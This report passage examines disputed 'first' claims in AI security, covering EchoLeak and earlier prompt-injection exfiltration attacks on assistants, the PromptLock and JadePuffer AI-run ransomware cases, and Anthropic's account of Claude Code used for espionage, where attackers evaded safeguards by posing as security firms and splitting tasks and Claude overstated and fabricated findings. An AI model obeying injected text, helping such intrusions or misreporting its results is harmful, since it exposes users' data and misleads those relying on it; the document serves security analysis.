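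Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, removed that step. He reported a flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him in June that it had fixed the flaw. In his post *Bing Chat*, he explains that a comment or advertisement on a web page could take over the assistant when a user chatted with it about the page. The assistant then wrote an image address containing a summary of the page and the conversation, and the browser fetched it "without user interaction".

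His attack on Google's assistant Bard that autumn resembles EchoLeak even more closely. The hostile text was in a shared Google document. Google, like Microsoft later, allowed images only from approved sites, and Rehberger got round this by running a small program on one of Google's own sites. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, he called the image step "zero click". In April 2024 he used the term again, in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, for an attack on Google NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about uploaded files.

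By August 2024 he had also stolen data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a malicious email could make the assistant search the victim's other messages, find a login code and hide it in a link as invisible characters, though this time the victim had to click the link.

| Attack | How the outside text arrived | What could leak | How it left | Click on a link? |
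|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, fixed June 2023 | Web page the user was viewing | Page and conversation | Automatic image | No |
| Google Bard, fixed October 2023 | Shared document brought into the chat | Conversation | Automatic image, through an approved Google site | No |
| Google NotebookLM, published April 2024 | File the user uploaded | That file and others uploaded with it | Automatic image | No |
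| Microsoft 365 Copilot, published August 2024 | Email or shared document | Other emails and documents | Link with hidden text | Yes |
| EchoLeak, published June 2025 | Email that Copilot's own search retrieved | Anything in Copilot's working material | Automatic image, through an approved Microsoft site | No |

EchoLeak arrived by email and reached rich private data, like the 2024 Copilot attack, and sent that data out automatically, like the 2023 attacks. Aim contributed the padding that made Copilot likely to retrieve the email and the ways to bypass Microsoft's particular filters. Some of those defences existed because of earlier work. After Rehberger reported a flaw in Bing Chat, he noticed that it had begun to restrict the sources of its images, and EchoLeak had to bypass the same kind of restriction.

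### A pattern seen in a dozen products

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison, who had followed these attacks on his blog since 2023, called EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products" (Willison, 2025). His earlier list supports that figure, with 14 examples from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator in February 2025, including Slack, Amazon Q, Grok and an app for Anthropic's Claude. He added that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left.

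Willison also objected to Aim's name for the technique, "LLM scope violation", which covers cases where untrusted text leads a model to use private data that the text's author could not see. He thought the pattern was not new and did not need a term. Ravia defends Aim's term by comparing it with "stack overflow", arguing that having a name for that one kind of memory error helped programmers develop a defence specific to it. A more precise name could help in the same way, but "LLM scope violation" does not distinguish EchoLeak from earlier attacks. Rehberger's 2024 email also came from outside the organisation and made Copilot fetch private messages.

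The two sides agree about the cause. Gruss told Goldman that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and Willison wrote that a language model cannot consider where each piece of its input came from. Gruss also compared the problem with software flaws of the 1990s, which fits poorly with the claim that EchoLeak was unprecedented. Willison was promoting his own label, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but he had described the same danger long before EchoLeak. When he wrote about the Bard attack in *Hacking Google Bard* (2023), he called such attacks "inevitable" wherever an assistant combines private data with untrusted input.

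### Which firsts survive

EchoLeak was not the first zero-click attack on an AI assistant if the term means only that the victim need not click on a link, because Bing Chat leaked data that way two years earlier. Aim's claim holds against the earlier attacks described here if the term also means that the victim never directs the assistant to the hostile material, although an unknown attack could still disprove it. In Rehberger's attacks, the Bing Chat user was viewing the hostile page, the Bard user had brought the document into the chat, and the NotebookLM user had uploaded the file. In EchoLeak, Copilot found Aim's email by itself. Rehberger had also warned in August 2024 that an attacker could use Copilot's retrieval to deliver hostile text, but he did not publish a demonstration.

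The claim is more accurate if it is limited to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rehberger's attack needed a click, as did one that Michael Bargury presented at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, which Willison describes in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. EchoLeak can reasonably be called the first published theft of data from Copilot without a click. But it was not the first practical attack on Copilot, or on language-model applications generally. Rehberger had sent Microsoft a complete working demonstration in February 2024, a few weeks after the company closed his initial report as low severity.

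Other AI flaws had CVEs before EchoLeak, so "first with a CVE" is wrong as a claim about AI flaws in general. In April 2023, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) recorded a prompt injection flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, that let attackers run their own code. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds analysis to CVE entries, lists another in an email-writing assistant in *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024). If any machine learning counts as AI, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* is an even earlier example. It describes how attackers could copy an email filter's machine-learning model and use the copy to write messages that would get past the original. The Copilot brand also had an earlier entry. GCVE (2024), a public copy of the records, includes a data leak in Microsoft Copilot Studio from August 2024, though that was a conventional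 web flaw.

More narrowly, EchoLeak might be the first zero-click theft of data by prompt injection to receive a CVE, but that would be partly because Microsoft changed when it issues them. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that companies running software on their own servers used to say nothing about repaired flaws unless customers had to act. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start issuing CVEs for critical flaws in such software even when customers had nothing to do. It had fixed a flaw in Bing Chat a year earlier, and Rehberger's account of that flaw gives no CVE number.

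### In the headlines

News outlets mostly repeated Aim's broadest wording. Goldman stated as fact that EchoLeak "is the first known 'zero-click' attack on an AI agent", while Ravia described Copilot as a chatbot. If Copilot is an agent because it can search a user's mail, then so was Bard, which could search Gmail and Google Drive in 2023. "Attack" is also imprecise, because only researchers are known to have carried it out. The headline of Kundu's TechSpot story, *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, uses the word for the vulnerability that Microsoft fixed.

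Other outlets were more careful in places. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) said that the flaw "could have allowed" theft. The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* called it a "first-ever" attack but added that there was no data breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opened with "In a world first" and only later attributed the claim to the researchers. It also quoted Aim as calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack", but the copy of Aim's post now on the website of Cato Networks, a security company, has "the first practical attack". Aim may have circulated two drafts, or someone may have edited one, but the different wording turns a claim about the method into a claim that it came first.

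The claim that EchoLeak was the first AI vulnerability with a CVE classification came from the press, not from Aim's post. It appeared in TechFinitive's *EchoLeak zero-click vulnerability for Microsoft 365 Copilot AI is a world first*. The reporter could have disproved it by searching the CVE list for "prompt injection".

### "First Real-World"

Two researchers at George Washington University then repeated the claim in an academic paper, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), whose full title calls the attack the "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit" against a language-model product in live use. The paper appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of a symposium series run by AAAI, an association for AI research, five months after Willison had named the precursors.

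"Real-world" in the paper's title could mean that criminals used the exploit on somebody. The paper rules that out, reporting no evidence of exploitation and saying that Aim and Microsoft closed the hole before any harm. The term could also mean that the exploit worked on a product with customers, but that was equally true of the attacks on Bing Chat and Bard. To distinguish EchoLeak from those attacks, the title would have to include Aim's extra condition that the victim never directs the assistant to the hostile material.

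Reddy and Gujral also write that before EchoLeak such attacks were "largely considered theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches". But Rehberger had made them work on real products in 2023, and EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either. The paper also says that Microsoft issued "emergency patches", although its own timeline runs from a report in January to a full fix in May.

The paper is still useful for its clear explanation of how the attack got past each defence and for the repairs it proposes, such as keeping text from outside senders separate from internal documents and tracking where each passage came from. But its account of events rests almost entirely on Aim's publication and the coverage that followed, so it is not independent support for the claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability.

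### Why it was still important news

Aim and the reporters could reasonably reply to most of this that EchoLeak deserved attention whatever came before it. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. The assistant could read the material those businesses most wanted to protect. Anyone could send the email, and Aim knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent the attack. Microsoft had also received two years of warnings and built several defences, so customers learned more from an attack chain that defeated all those defences than they would have from an attack on an unprotected chatbot.

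The severity score supports this, although it is less settled than the coverage suggested. GCVE (2025) lists both Microsoft's score of 9.3 and the NVD's 7.5. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack was easy and needed no action by the user. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data as well as read it. Unusually, the vendor rated its own flaw more severely than the government's analysts did. The identifier was also useful, because it gave everyone a common name for a flaw that Microsoft might have fixed without announcing it two years earlier.

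Novelty may also explain part of the delay. Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about the problem. He said Microsoft had called the finding "super groundbreaking for them". The quotation is Aim's account of a private conversation, and Microsoft's public statement does not describe the finding in similar terms. Even if the quotation is accurate, "for them" limits the claim to Microsoft's own experience.

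Outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone used the flaw before May 2025, which weakens the assurance that nobody was harmed. The emailed instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen little more than a broken image, and Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in the CVE record, which means that it knew of no cases.

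Microsoft describes EchoLeak in a single sentence in the CVE list, as command injection in Copilot that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The entry contains no claim of novelty. The publicity did little to distort the counts, categories, severity or causes in the official record. The distortion is in the TechFinitive story and the paper's title.

### More leaks from Copilot

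The finders and vendors of later flaws mostly presented them as separate discoveries, not as successors to EchoLeak. In October 2025 Microsoft recorded another command injection flaw in Copilot. It was scored 9.3, as EchoLeak was, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives it nearly the same description. Another, scored 7.1, followed in March 2026, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes it with the same sentence used for EchoLeak.

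The security company Varonis found and named two more Copilot vulnerabilities. *Reprompt* (2026), published in January, describes "a new attack flow" against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that began when a victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June, describes a "new three-stage vulnerability chain" in the business version that could expose emails, files and login codes, also after one click. Varonis acknowledged that two of SearchLeak's three parts were "classic web security bugs" and called the third, in which a link carries instructions into the assistant, a "relatively new class".

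EchoLeak arrived by email and needed no click, while Varonis's two attacks arrived through a link, so an engineer would have to repair different parts of the product. Whether an attack requires user action can also be disputed. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reported that Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 because the user had to do something, while the NVD scored it at 7.5 on the basis that the user did not.

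For a company deciding whether to let an assistant read its mail, the similarities are more important. EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak all let an outsider's instructions reach an assistant that could read private data and had a way to send it out. Each repair closed one route. A customer who read only the announcements would have seen a series of new tricks, each already fixed, and might have missed that the underlying weakness remained. The CVE entries, by contrast, make the flaws look alike without explaining what they share. In February 2026, EchoLeak's entry moved from the weakness category for command injection to a broader one for injection of any kind, according to the edit history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

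Willison had been publicly collecting cases of this recurring class of flaw in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, which continued into 2026, so the failure was in not linking the records. A short note in each CVE entry pointing to earlier flaws of the same kind would have fixed much of the problem.

The OECD's automated monitor recorded both Rehberger's 2024 attack and SearchLeak, but exaggerated them. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls his demonstration a "realized" attack. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm", whereas The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes only what an attacker could have done. Both flaws were hazards by the OECD's own definitions.

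## PromptLock and JadePuffer: two claims of the first AI ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. In August 2025 the antivirus company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program turned out to be a university experiment. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. That attack had a real victim, and Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer.

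### A program with no victims

ESET researchers found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan, and announced it on 26 August 2025. PromptLock uses gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write the code for finding and encrypting files, which ordinary ransomware already contains. It sends the model prewritten prompts, and the model replies with short scripts that PromptLock runs to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. The scripts differ from one run to the next, so antivirus software that looks for known code may miss them.

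ESET (2025) wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The function for destroying files did not seem to exist yet. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) also reported that the Bitcoin address in the program's prompt traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, which would be an odd choice for an attacker who wanted to be paid. ESET did not say who had written the program. It argued that the discovery showed how criminals could use AI tools to "supercharge" ransomware, and it recommended its own threat report to readers.

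The caveat about attacks was in ESET's notice before the company added an update at the top. It appears in a copy from 28 August, PrimeTel's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025).

Many headlines repeated the claim of a "first" without the caveat. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, wrote on 27 August that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", which normally means in use against real targets. The next day, CyberMaterial published *AI Systems Used for Ransomware Attacks* (2025), although nobody had seen any such attacks. The headline of TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* added that "we should all be worried", and the words "proof of concept" appeared only in the article. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, put "First-Ever" in the title of its alert, *PromptLock* (2025), and the policy observatory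 Digital Watch did the same in *Researchers uncover first-ever AI-powered ransomware ‘Promptlock’*. ITPro was more careful with *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*.

The samples came from Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, and his colleagues. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned where the samples came from two days after its announcement. ESET's update is dated 3 September, so if the university's timing is right, the original notice went uncorrected for nearly a week after ESET knew.

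In the update, ESET wrote that the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, which was fair. It also insisted that the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That claim holds only if "AI-powered" means that the ransomware calls on a model during the attack, as PromptLock does. On 27 August, as Infosecurity Magazine also reported, the AI company Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. In that case, AI helped to write the software beforehand.

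Even then, MalTerminal could be older than PromptLock. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate malicious code, and one article described it as GPT-4-powered ransomware. GPT-4 came out more than two years before gpt-oss-20b, the model PromptLock uses. ESET's claim still holds on this point because ESET wrote "known", and coverage of MalTerminal as ransomware came later.

### What the prototype could do

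*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), by Raz and his colleagues, describes a system of the same name in which a model carries out an attack from the first survey of a machine to the ransom note. They tested it in three environments (personal computers, company servers and industrial control systems). iTnews reported that the models correctly flagged between 63 and 96 per cent of sensitive files, depending on the environment. One full attack used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost roughly $0.70 through a commercial service, while an attacker using a free model would pay no fee.

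The prototype could not spread between computers or persist on a machine, and it lacked advanced ways to avoid detection. The experiment showed that a modest model could handle the work that follows a break-in, but did not test whether a model could carry out the break-in itself.

The correction of the PromptLock story then exaggerated ESET's mistake, which was to miss where the program came from. iTnews, which the university had contacted, wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware by malicious actors. Raz told iTnews that the alarm came from an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was in the wild, and that such systems were evidently good enough to deceive experts. Some reporters had believed the prototype was in the wild, but ESET had written nearly the opposite in its notice. The researchers had an interest in this version, because a larger mistake by ESET made their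 prototype look more impressive. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* repeated it, stating that ESET had initially mistaken the prototype for an active threat.

### A prototype among attackers' tools

As of 28 May 2026, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, an entry in its automated monitor, named the university, noted that nobody had deployed the program maliciously, and correctly classed it as a hazard. But the monitor also labels each press article separately, and it labelled two of the five in this entry as incidents. One, published by the broadcaster eNCA on 6 September, still announced the "first ever" AI ransomware three days after ESET's update. The reason given for the label was that the ransomware encrypts or locks people's data and therefore causes harm, although it had never locked anybody's. A researcher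 who counts articles labelled as incidents, rather than entries, will therefore pick up two for a program that had no victims.

In November 2025, Google published a threat report with a table of malware with novel AI capabilities that its analysts had detected that year. The table listed PromptLock, a laboratory prototype, alongside programs that Google had observed in operations, such as QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and other credentials. A list of technical capabilities can reasonably include a prototype, but SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) made PromptLock look like an attacker's tool. The article began by saying that attackers were now using AI-enabled malware in active operations, then named PromptLock among the examples of "a notable first". It was the second time in under three months that PromptLock had been called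 a first.

The OECD's monitor created a separate entry based on coverage of Google's report, OECD's *AI-Powered Malware Enables Adaptive Cyberattacks* (2025), and classed it as an incident. That classification had a sound basis, because Google linked one of the programs, PROMPTSTEAL, to a Russian state group's operations against Ukrainian targets, as iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported. However, some of the entry's machine-written reasoning also lists ransomware and data encryption as harm that had already happened. The entry does not name PromptLock, so the connection is uncertain, but the prototype is the obvious candidate. If so, the classification is still right, but some of the damage described happened only in a laboratory.

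### An agent in somebody's database

JadePuffer did real damage, if Sysdig's account is correct. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the company's report of 1 July 2026, described what Sysdig assessed to be "the first documented case of agentic ransomware". Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, defined agentic ransomware as a complete extortion operation that a large language model drives from end to end. Sysdig qualified its claim with the words "assess" and "documented", and Clark's definition makes the category fairly exact.

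The attack began on a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. Langflow had a known flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The agent searched the machine for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI and cloud services. It copied Langflow's database and tried default passwords on nearby services. It also set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

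From there it attacked a second server, which held a production database and Nacos, an Alibaba system that stores the settings of other programs. The agent logged in to the database as administrator and created an administrator account in Nacos. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new table. Then it deleted whole databases, adding comments to its code about which ones were worth the most.

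Clark acknowledged that none of the individual techniques was novel or sophisticated. One of the Nacos weaknesses dated from 2021, and the default key the agent used to forge a login had been public since 2020. He argued that the novelty was that a model had combined these old methods into a whole operation.

### How Sysdig identified a language model

Clark offered four lines of evidence that a model was at work. The most precise is the agent's recovery from a failed login to Nacos. The agent created an administrator account at 19:34:24, and 12 seconds later it tried to log in and failed. It then tested two possible causes at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of new code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a different method. The login worked 11 seconds later.

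A person could hardly read the error, find the cause and write that code in 31 seconds. A script written in advance could react as fast, but whoever wrote it would have had to foresee this fault, and the agent made similarly specific repairs elsewhere. For example, when a deletion failed because other data depended on it, the next command switched off the check that had blocked it. The speed and specificity of these repairs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they cannot show whether a person was watching.

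The attacker's code was also full of comments explaining in plain English what each step was for. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, but language models routinely do. An attacker could fake such comments, but would have little apparent reason to do so in more than 600 separate pieces of code.

Clark's third line of evidence is stronger, although his report describes it only vaguely. He explained it in August in the *JADEPUFFER* episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026). Sysdig had planted encoded paragraphs of ordinary prose in the system, some in rare languages, that mentioned the location of a file or service. A conventional scanning program would find nothing in them to extract, but a model that decoded and read the text would work out the location and go there. Sysdig watched the attacker do this.

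This method suggests that Sysdig controlled the Langflow server, probably as a decoy, or had the owner's help. Sysdig's evidence about the second server came from commands it captured on the first, and it has not named the victim. Outsiders can check their own systems for the network addresses Sysdig published, but Sysdig's account is their only evidence of the damage.

The fourth item was the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it on purpose. Clark wrote that Sysdig could not tell which. Because the address fits both explanations, it is weak evidence for either. When Clark (2026) summed up the case in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July, he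 listed only the other three items.

### The person who chose the victim

A model can carry out every step of an attack that a person has planned. Clark made this distinction when he told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a human "still set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. In August he told the podcast that there is "always a human behind it".

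The administrator's password for the database also suggests that a person was involved. Clark reports that Sysdig did not see the agent take it from the victim's systems and that its origin is unknown. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reported that a human had found the initial credentials. That is the most likely explanation, but the agent might have collected the password in a session that Sysdig did not record, as Clark mentions sessions weeks apart.

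Clark's report did not rule out human involvement. He defines an "agentic threat actor" as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent, and that operator could be a person. But he also describes "a fully automated campaign" and an autonomous agent that reasoned about its targets, and he never says who picked the victim. He uses the name JADEPUFFER sometimes for the operator and sometimes for the model's own actions.

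Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, objected to this blurring on 6 July. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he said that second-hand reports had focused on the model and overlooked the operator. He feared that readers would blame AI instead of the criminals and believe that such attacks now choose their own targets. Expel competes with Sysdig for the attention of the same customers, and a calm response can also be good advertising. Still, Clark's later statements support Walton's main point.

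Small changes in wording altered what the press coverage claimed about human involvement. On 3 July, the headline of The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) said there was "no human at the keyboard", which matches what Clark told CyberScoop because it concerns who typed the commands. Three days later, the same outlet's summary of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, said there was "no human directing it", which Clark's account contradicts. On 8 July, the headline of Cawley (2026), *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, included the phrase "run entirely by an LLM". Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign had already led to a similar dispute about autonomy.

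CyberScoop did the most to restore the human's role to the story, but it introduced a different error. It reported that Sysdig had found evidence of multiple models in the attack, and mentioned keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark describes those as keys the agent was looking for on the Langflow server. He does not identify the model that ran the attack or say that there was more than one.

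### A ransom that could not buy anything back

The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once, and did not store it or send it anywhere. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the configurations even by paying. This may be slightly too strong, because the agent evidently read the output of its other commands, so its own log, which Sysdig had no access to, might contain the key. But the key would not have restored the databases that the agent deleted. The agent claimed in a code comment that it had already backed them up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

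The payment address was also doubtful, so the operation looks more like vandalism with a ransom note. Whether it was "a complete extortion operation" depends on what counts as complete. The agent made a demand and left an email address that a victim could have written to, but the operator had no reliable way to collect the money and nothing to give in return.

Walton took these failures as signs of an amateur who had let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anybody kept the key. He treated the missing payment address as a fact, although Clark had left that question open. Sysdig drew a different conclusion from much the same evidence, writing that the skill needed to run ransomware had dropped to the cost of running an agent. The two views are largely compatible. On this evidence, AI helped an unskilled operator destroy a database, which supports Sysdig, but the operator failed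 to set up a working way to profit from it, which supports Expel.

That could change quickly. In the second attack Sysdig reported, on 20 July, the operator used ENCFORGE, a purpose-built program that encrypts files so that the holder of a private key can restore them.

### How "without human intervention" spread

Clark's report uses the phrase "without human intervention" once, in its account of the 31-second repair. The OECD's entry, *JADEPUFFER*, applies the phrase to the whole attack. As of 3 August 2026, the entry's title included the words "First Fully Autonomous", and its AI-generated summary said that the AI had harvested credentials, adapted, and encrypted or deleted the records without human intervention.

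| Question | Sysdig's report, 1 July | Clark's account in interviews | OECD entry, as of 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the steps? | A language model | A language model | A language model |
| Who chose the victim? | Not stated | A person | No person mentioned |
| Who set up the servers? | Not stated | A person | No person mentioned |
| Where did the database password come from? | Unknown | A person, according to press reports | The AI "harvested credentials" |
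| What happened "without human intervention"? | One repair to a failed login | The running of the attack, though not its planning | The whole campaign |

The summary is defensible if it refers only to the actions it lists, since Sysdig also believes the model performed those. The title overstates the model's autonomy, because a fully autonomous attack would include choosing the victim. Under this report's test for distortion, the entry has the right count and category, as JadePuffer was one event and caused harm, but it misstates the cause by leaving out the person who started the attack. Anyone who uses the entry to judge whether AI systems have begun to attack people on their own initiative will get the wrong answer.

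The AI Incident Database's editor was more careful, writing in *Incident 1578* that an operator "used" an agent and keeping "reportedly" and "allegedly". However, the entry dates the incident to 1 July, the day Sysdig published, while CyberScoop puts the attack in late June. The entry also reproduces the opening of a Dark Reading article that says the model succeeded "without a human operator", so the page contains both versions.

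The broad version of the claim also spread elsewhere. The security company WatchGuard wrote in its *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* that the attacker acted "without human intervention" and spread ransomware "across the network", but Sysdig had described the encryption of data on one database server. WatchGuard does note that most of what is known comes from Sysdig.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, opened its own account to public review until 8 August. The full title of Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) includes the phrase "Anatomy of the First Autonomous Agentic Ransomware Campaign". The opening sentence is more careful, crediting Sysdig and keeping the qualifiers "assesses" and "publicly documented". But the summary says the attacker pivoted through weakly protected storage to reach the production system, a connection Clark had not made. In Sysdig's report the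 agent did raid such storage, but nothing shows that this gave it the password for the victim's database.

All these accounts are based on Sysdig's report, or on articles about it. A policy researcher who found JadePuffer in two incident databases, a ransomware catalogue and an industry paper might wrongly conclude that four organisations had confirmed it. Such repetition makes the claim of a "first" seem more authoritative without adding any evidence that it is true.

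### Models that were not there

The second attack led to a larger error. Sysdig reported that the same operator had returned to the same Langflow server and tried to run ENCFORGE on its host machine. The program looks for about 180 file types, including many that store AI models and training data. Clark estimated that rebuilding one model could cost $75,000 to $500,000.

As of 29 July 2026, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* said that the attack had encrypted model files and training data and caused significant financial and operational harm. Clark told the podcast in August that there were no models on that system. The OECD could not have known this in July, but Clark's written report had not said that any model was lost either. It described what the program was built to destroy and what such a loss would cost. However, its opening paragraph encouraged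 the mistake by saying that the operator was using ransomware "to destroy" a trained AI model.

This entry distorts both the severity and the cause of the attack. If the server was a decoy, the attack may have harmed nobody, although it would still count as unauthorised access. The entry also calls the threat actor "an autonomous AI agent", which leaves the human operator out of both the definition and the account of the attack.

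Sysdig's account of the link between the two attacks is not entirely consistent. On the podcast, Clark's colleague Crystal Morin said both ransom notes had the same cryptocurrency wallet. But the second note, which Clark's report reproduces, has no wallet address, and Clark based the link on a shared email address. The conclusion that one operator was behind both attacks still looks sound, because the email address and a network address match.

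### What was new in each case

ESET's claim was easier for others to correct than Sysdig's because ESET had found a program, while Sysdig had observed an attack. ESET published digital fingerprints for seven samples, so anyone could examine the same files, and the program's makers recognised their work within days. Nobody can rerun the JadePuffer attack, and the public learned of its human operator mainly because reporters asked Clark and he answered frankly.

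The two companies also made different kinds of mistakes. ESET did not know that PromptLock came from a university, but it correctly reported no known attacks. As far as anyone can tell, Sysdig was right that somebody had attacked a real system, and at most it overstated how much of the operation the AI carried out. In both cases, the summaries and headlines distorted the facts more than the companies' own reports did.

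PromptLock was a technical demonstration of a new hazard. Raz and his colleagues showed that a program carrying only prompts could, as it ran, have a small, free model write working ransomware code for every stage of an attack after the break-in. A company that read in August 2025 that PromptLock was "in the wild" and searched its network for it was looking for something that had left the researchers' hands only as uploads to a scanning site.

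JadePuffer carried out that kind of attack outside the laboratory. Unlike the prototype, its agent broke in, moved to another server and repaired its own mistakes. But the agent was not the first to take part in extortion. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, make tactical decisions during the attacks and write ransom demands to suit each victim. JadePuffer was also not the first attacker to rely on an agent, since Clark said in August 2026 that Sysdig was tracking more than 100 such attackers.

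A narrower claim remains, that this was the first public report of a model carrying out a whole ransomware attack, including encryption, on a target that a person had chosen. No earlier case described here disproves it. The notes for Clark's own appearance on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast used a weaker phrase, "one of the first documented cases". Under either description, a company with an unpatched Langflow server needed to make the same repairs.

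## Anthropic's report of the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign

The dispute over how much of the JadePuffer attack an AI carried out repeated one from the previous autumn. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

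### What Anthropic reported

The attackers chose the targets and built a program that gave Claude Code its tasks and tracked the results. Once they entered a target, several copies of Claude scanned its network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. For most of this work, Claude ran ordinary open-source security tools. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

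An operator had to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic estimated that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign and that AI performed 80–90 per cent of the campaign.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The shorter account is milder, using "occasionally" but not "frequently".

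The title of Anthropic's report limits the "first" to reported espionage campaigns. In the text, Anthropic also said it believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". But an extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 had also used Claude Code against many organisations, so neither the tool nor the scale was new. Anthropic distinguished the two cases by how closely people had directed the work, so the broader claim depends on how much of the espionage campaign Claude ran itself.

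### A percentage of what?

Anthropic gave the AI's share as 80–90 per cent three times, but each time it was a share of something different. The full report refers to "tactical operations" and then to "all tactical work", while the shorter account refers to "the campaign". Anthropic also estimated the human share at 10–20 per cent of "total effort". "Tactical" work would presumably exclude choosing targets and building the framework, but "the campaign" and "total effort" should include them.

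Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but gave no formula. A reader cannot tell whether the percentage refers to actions, time or decisions.

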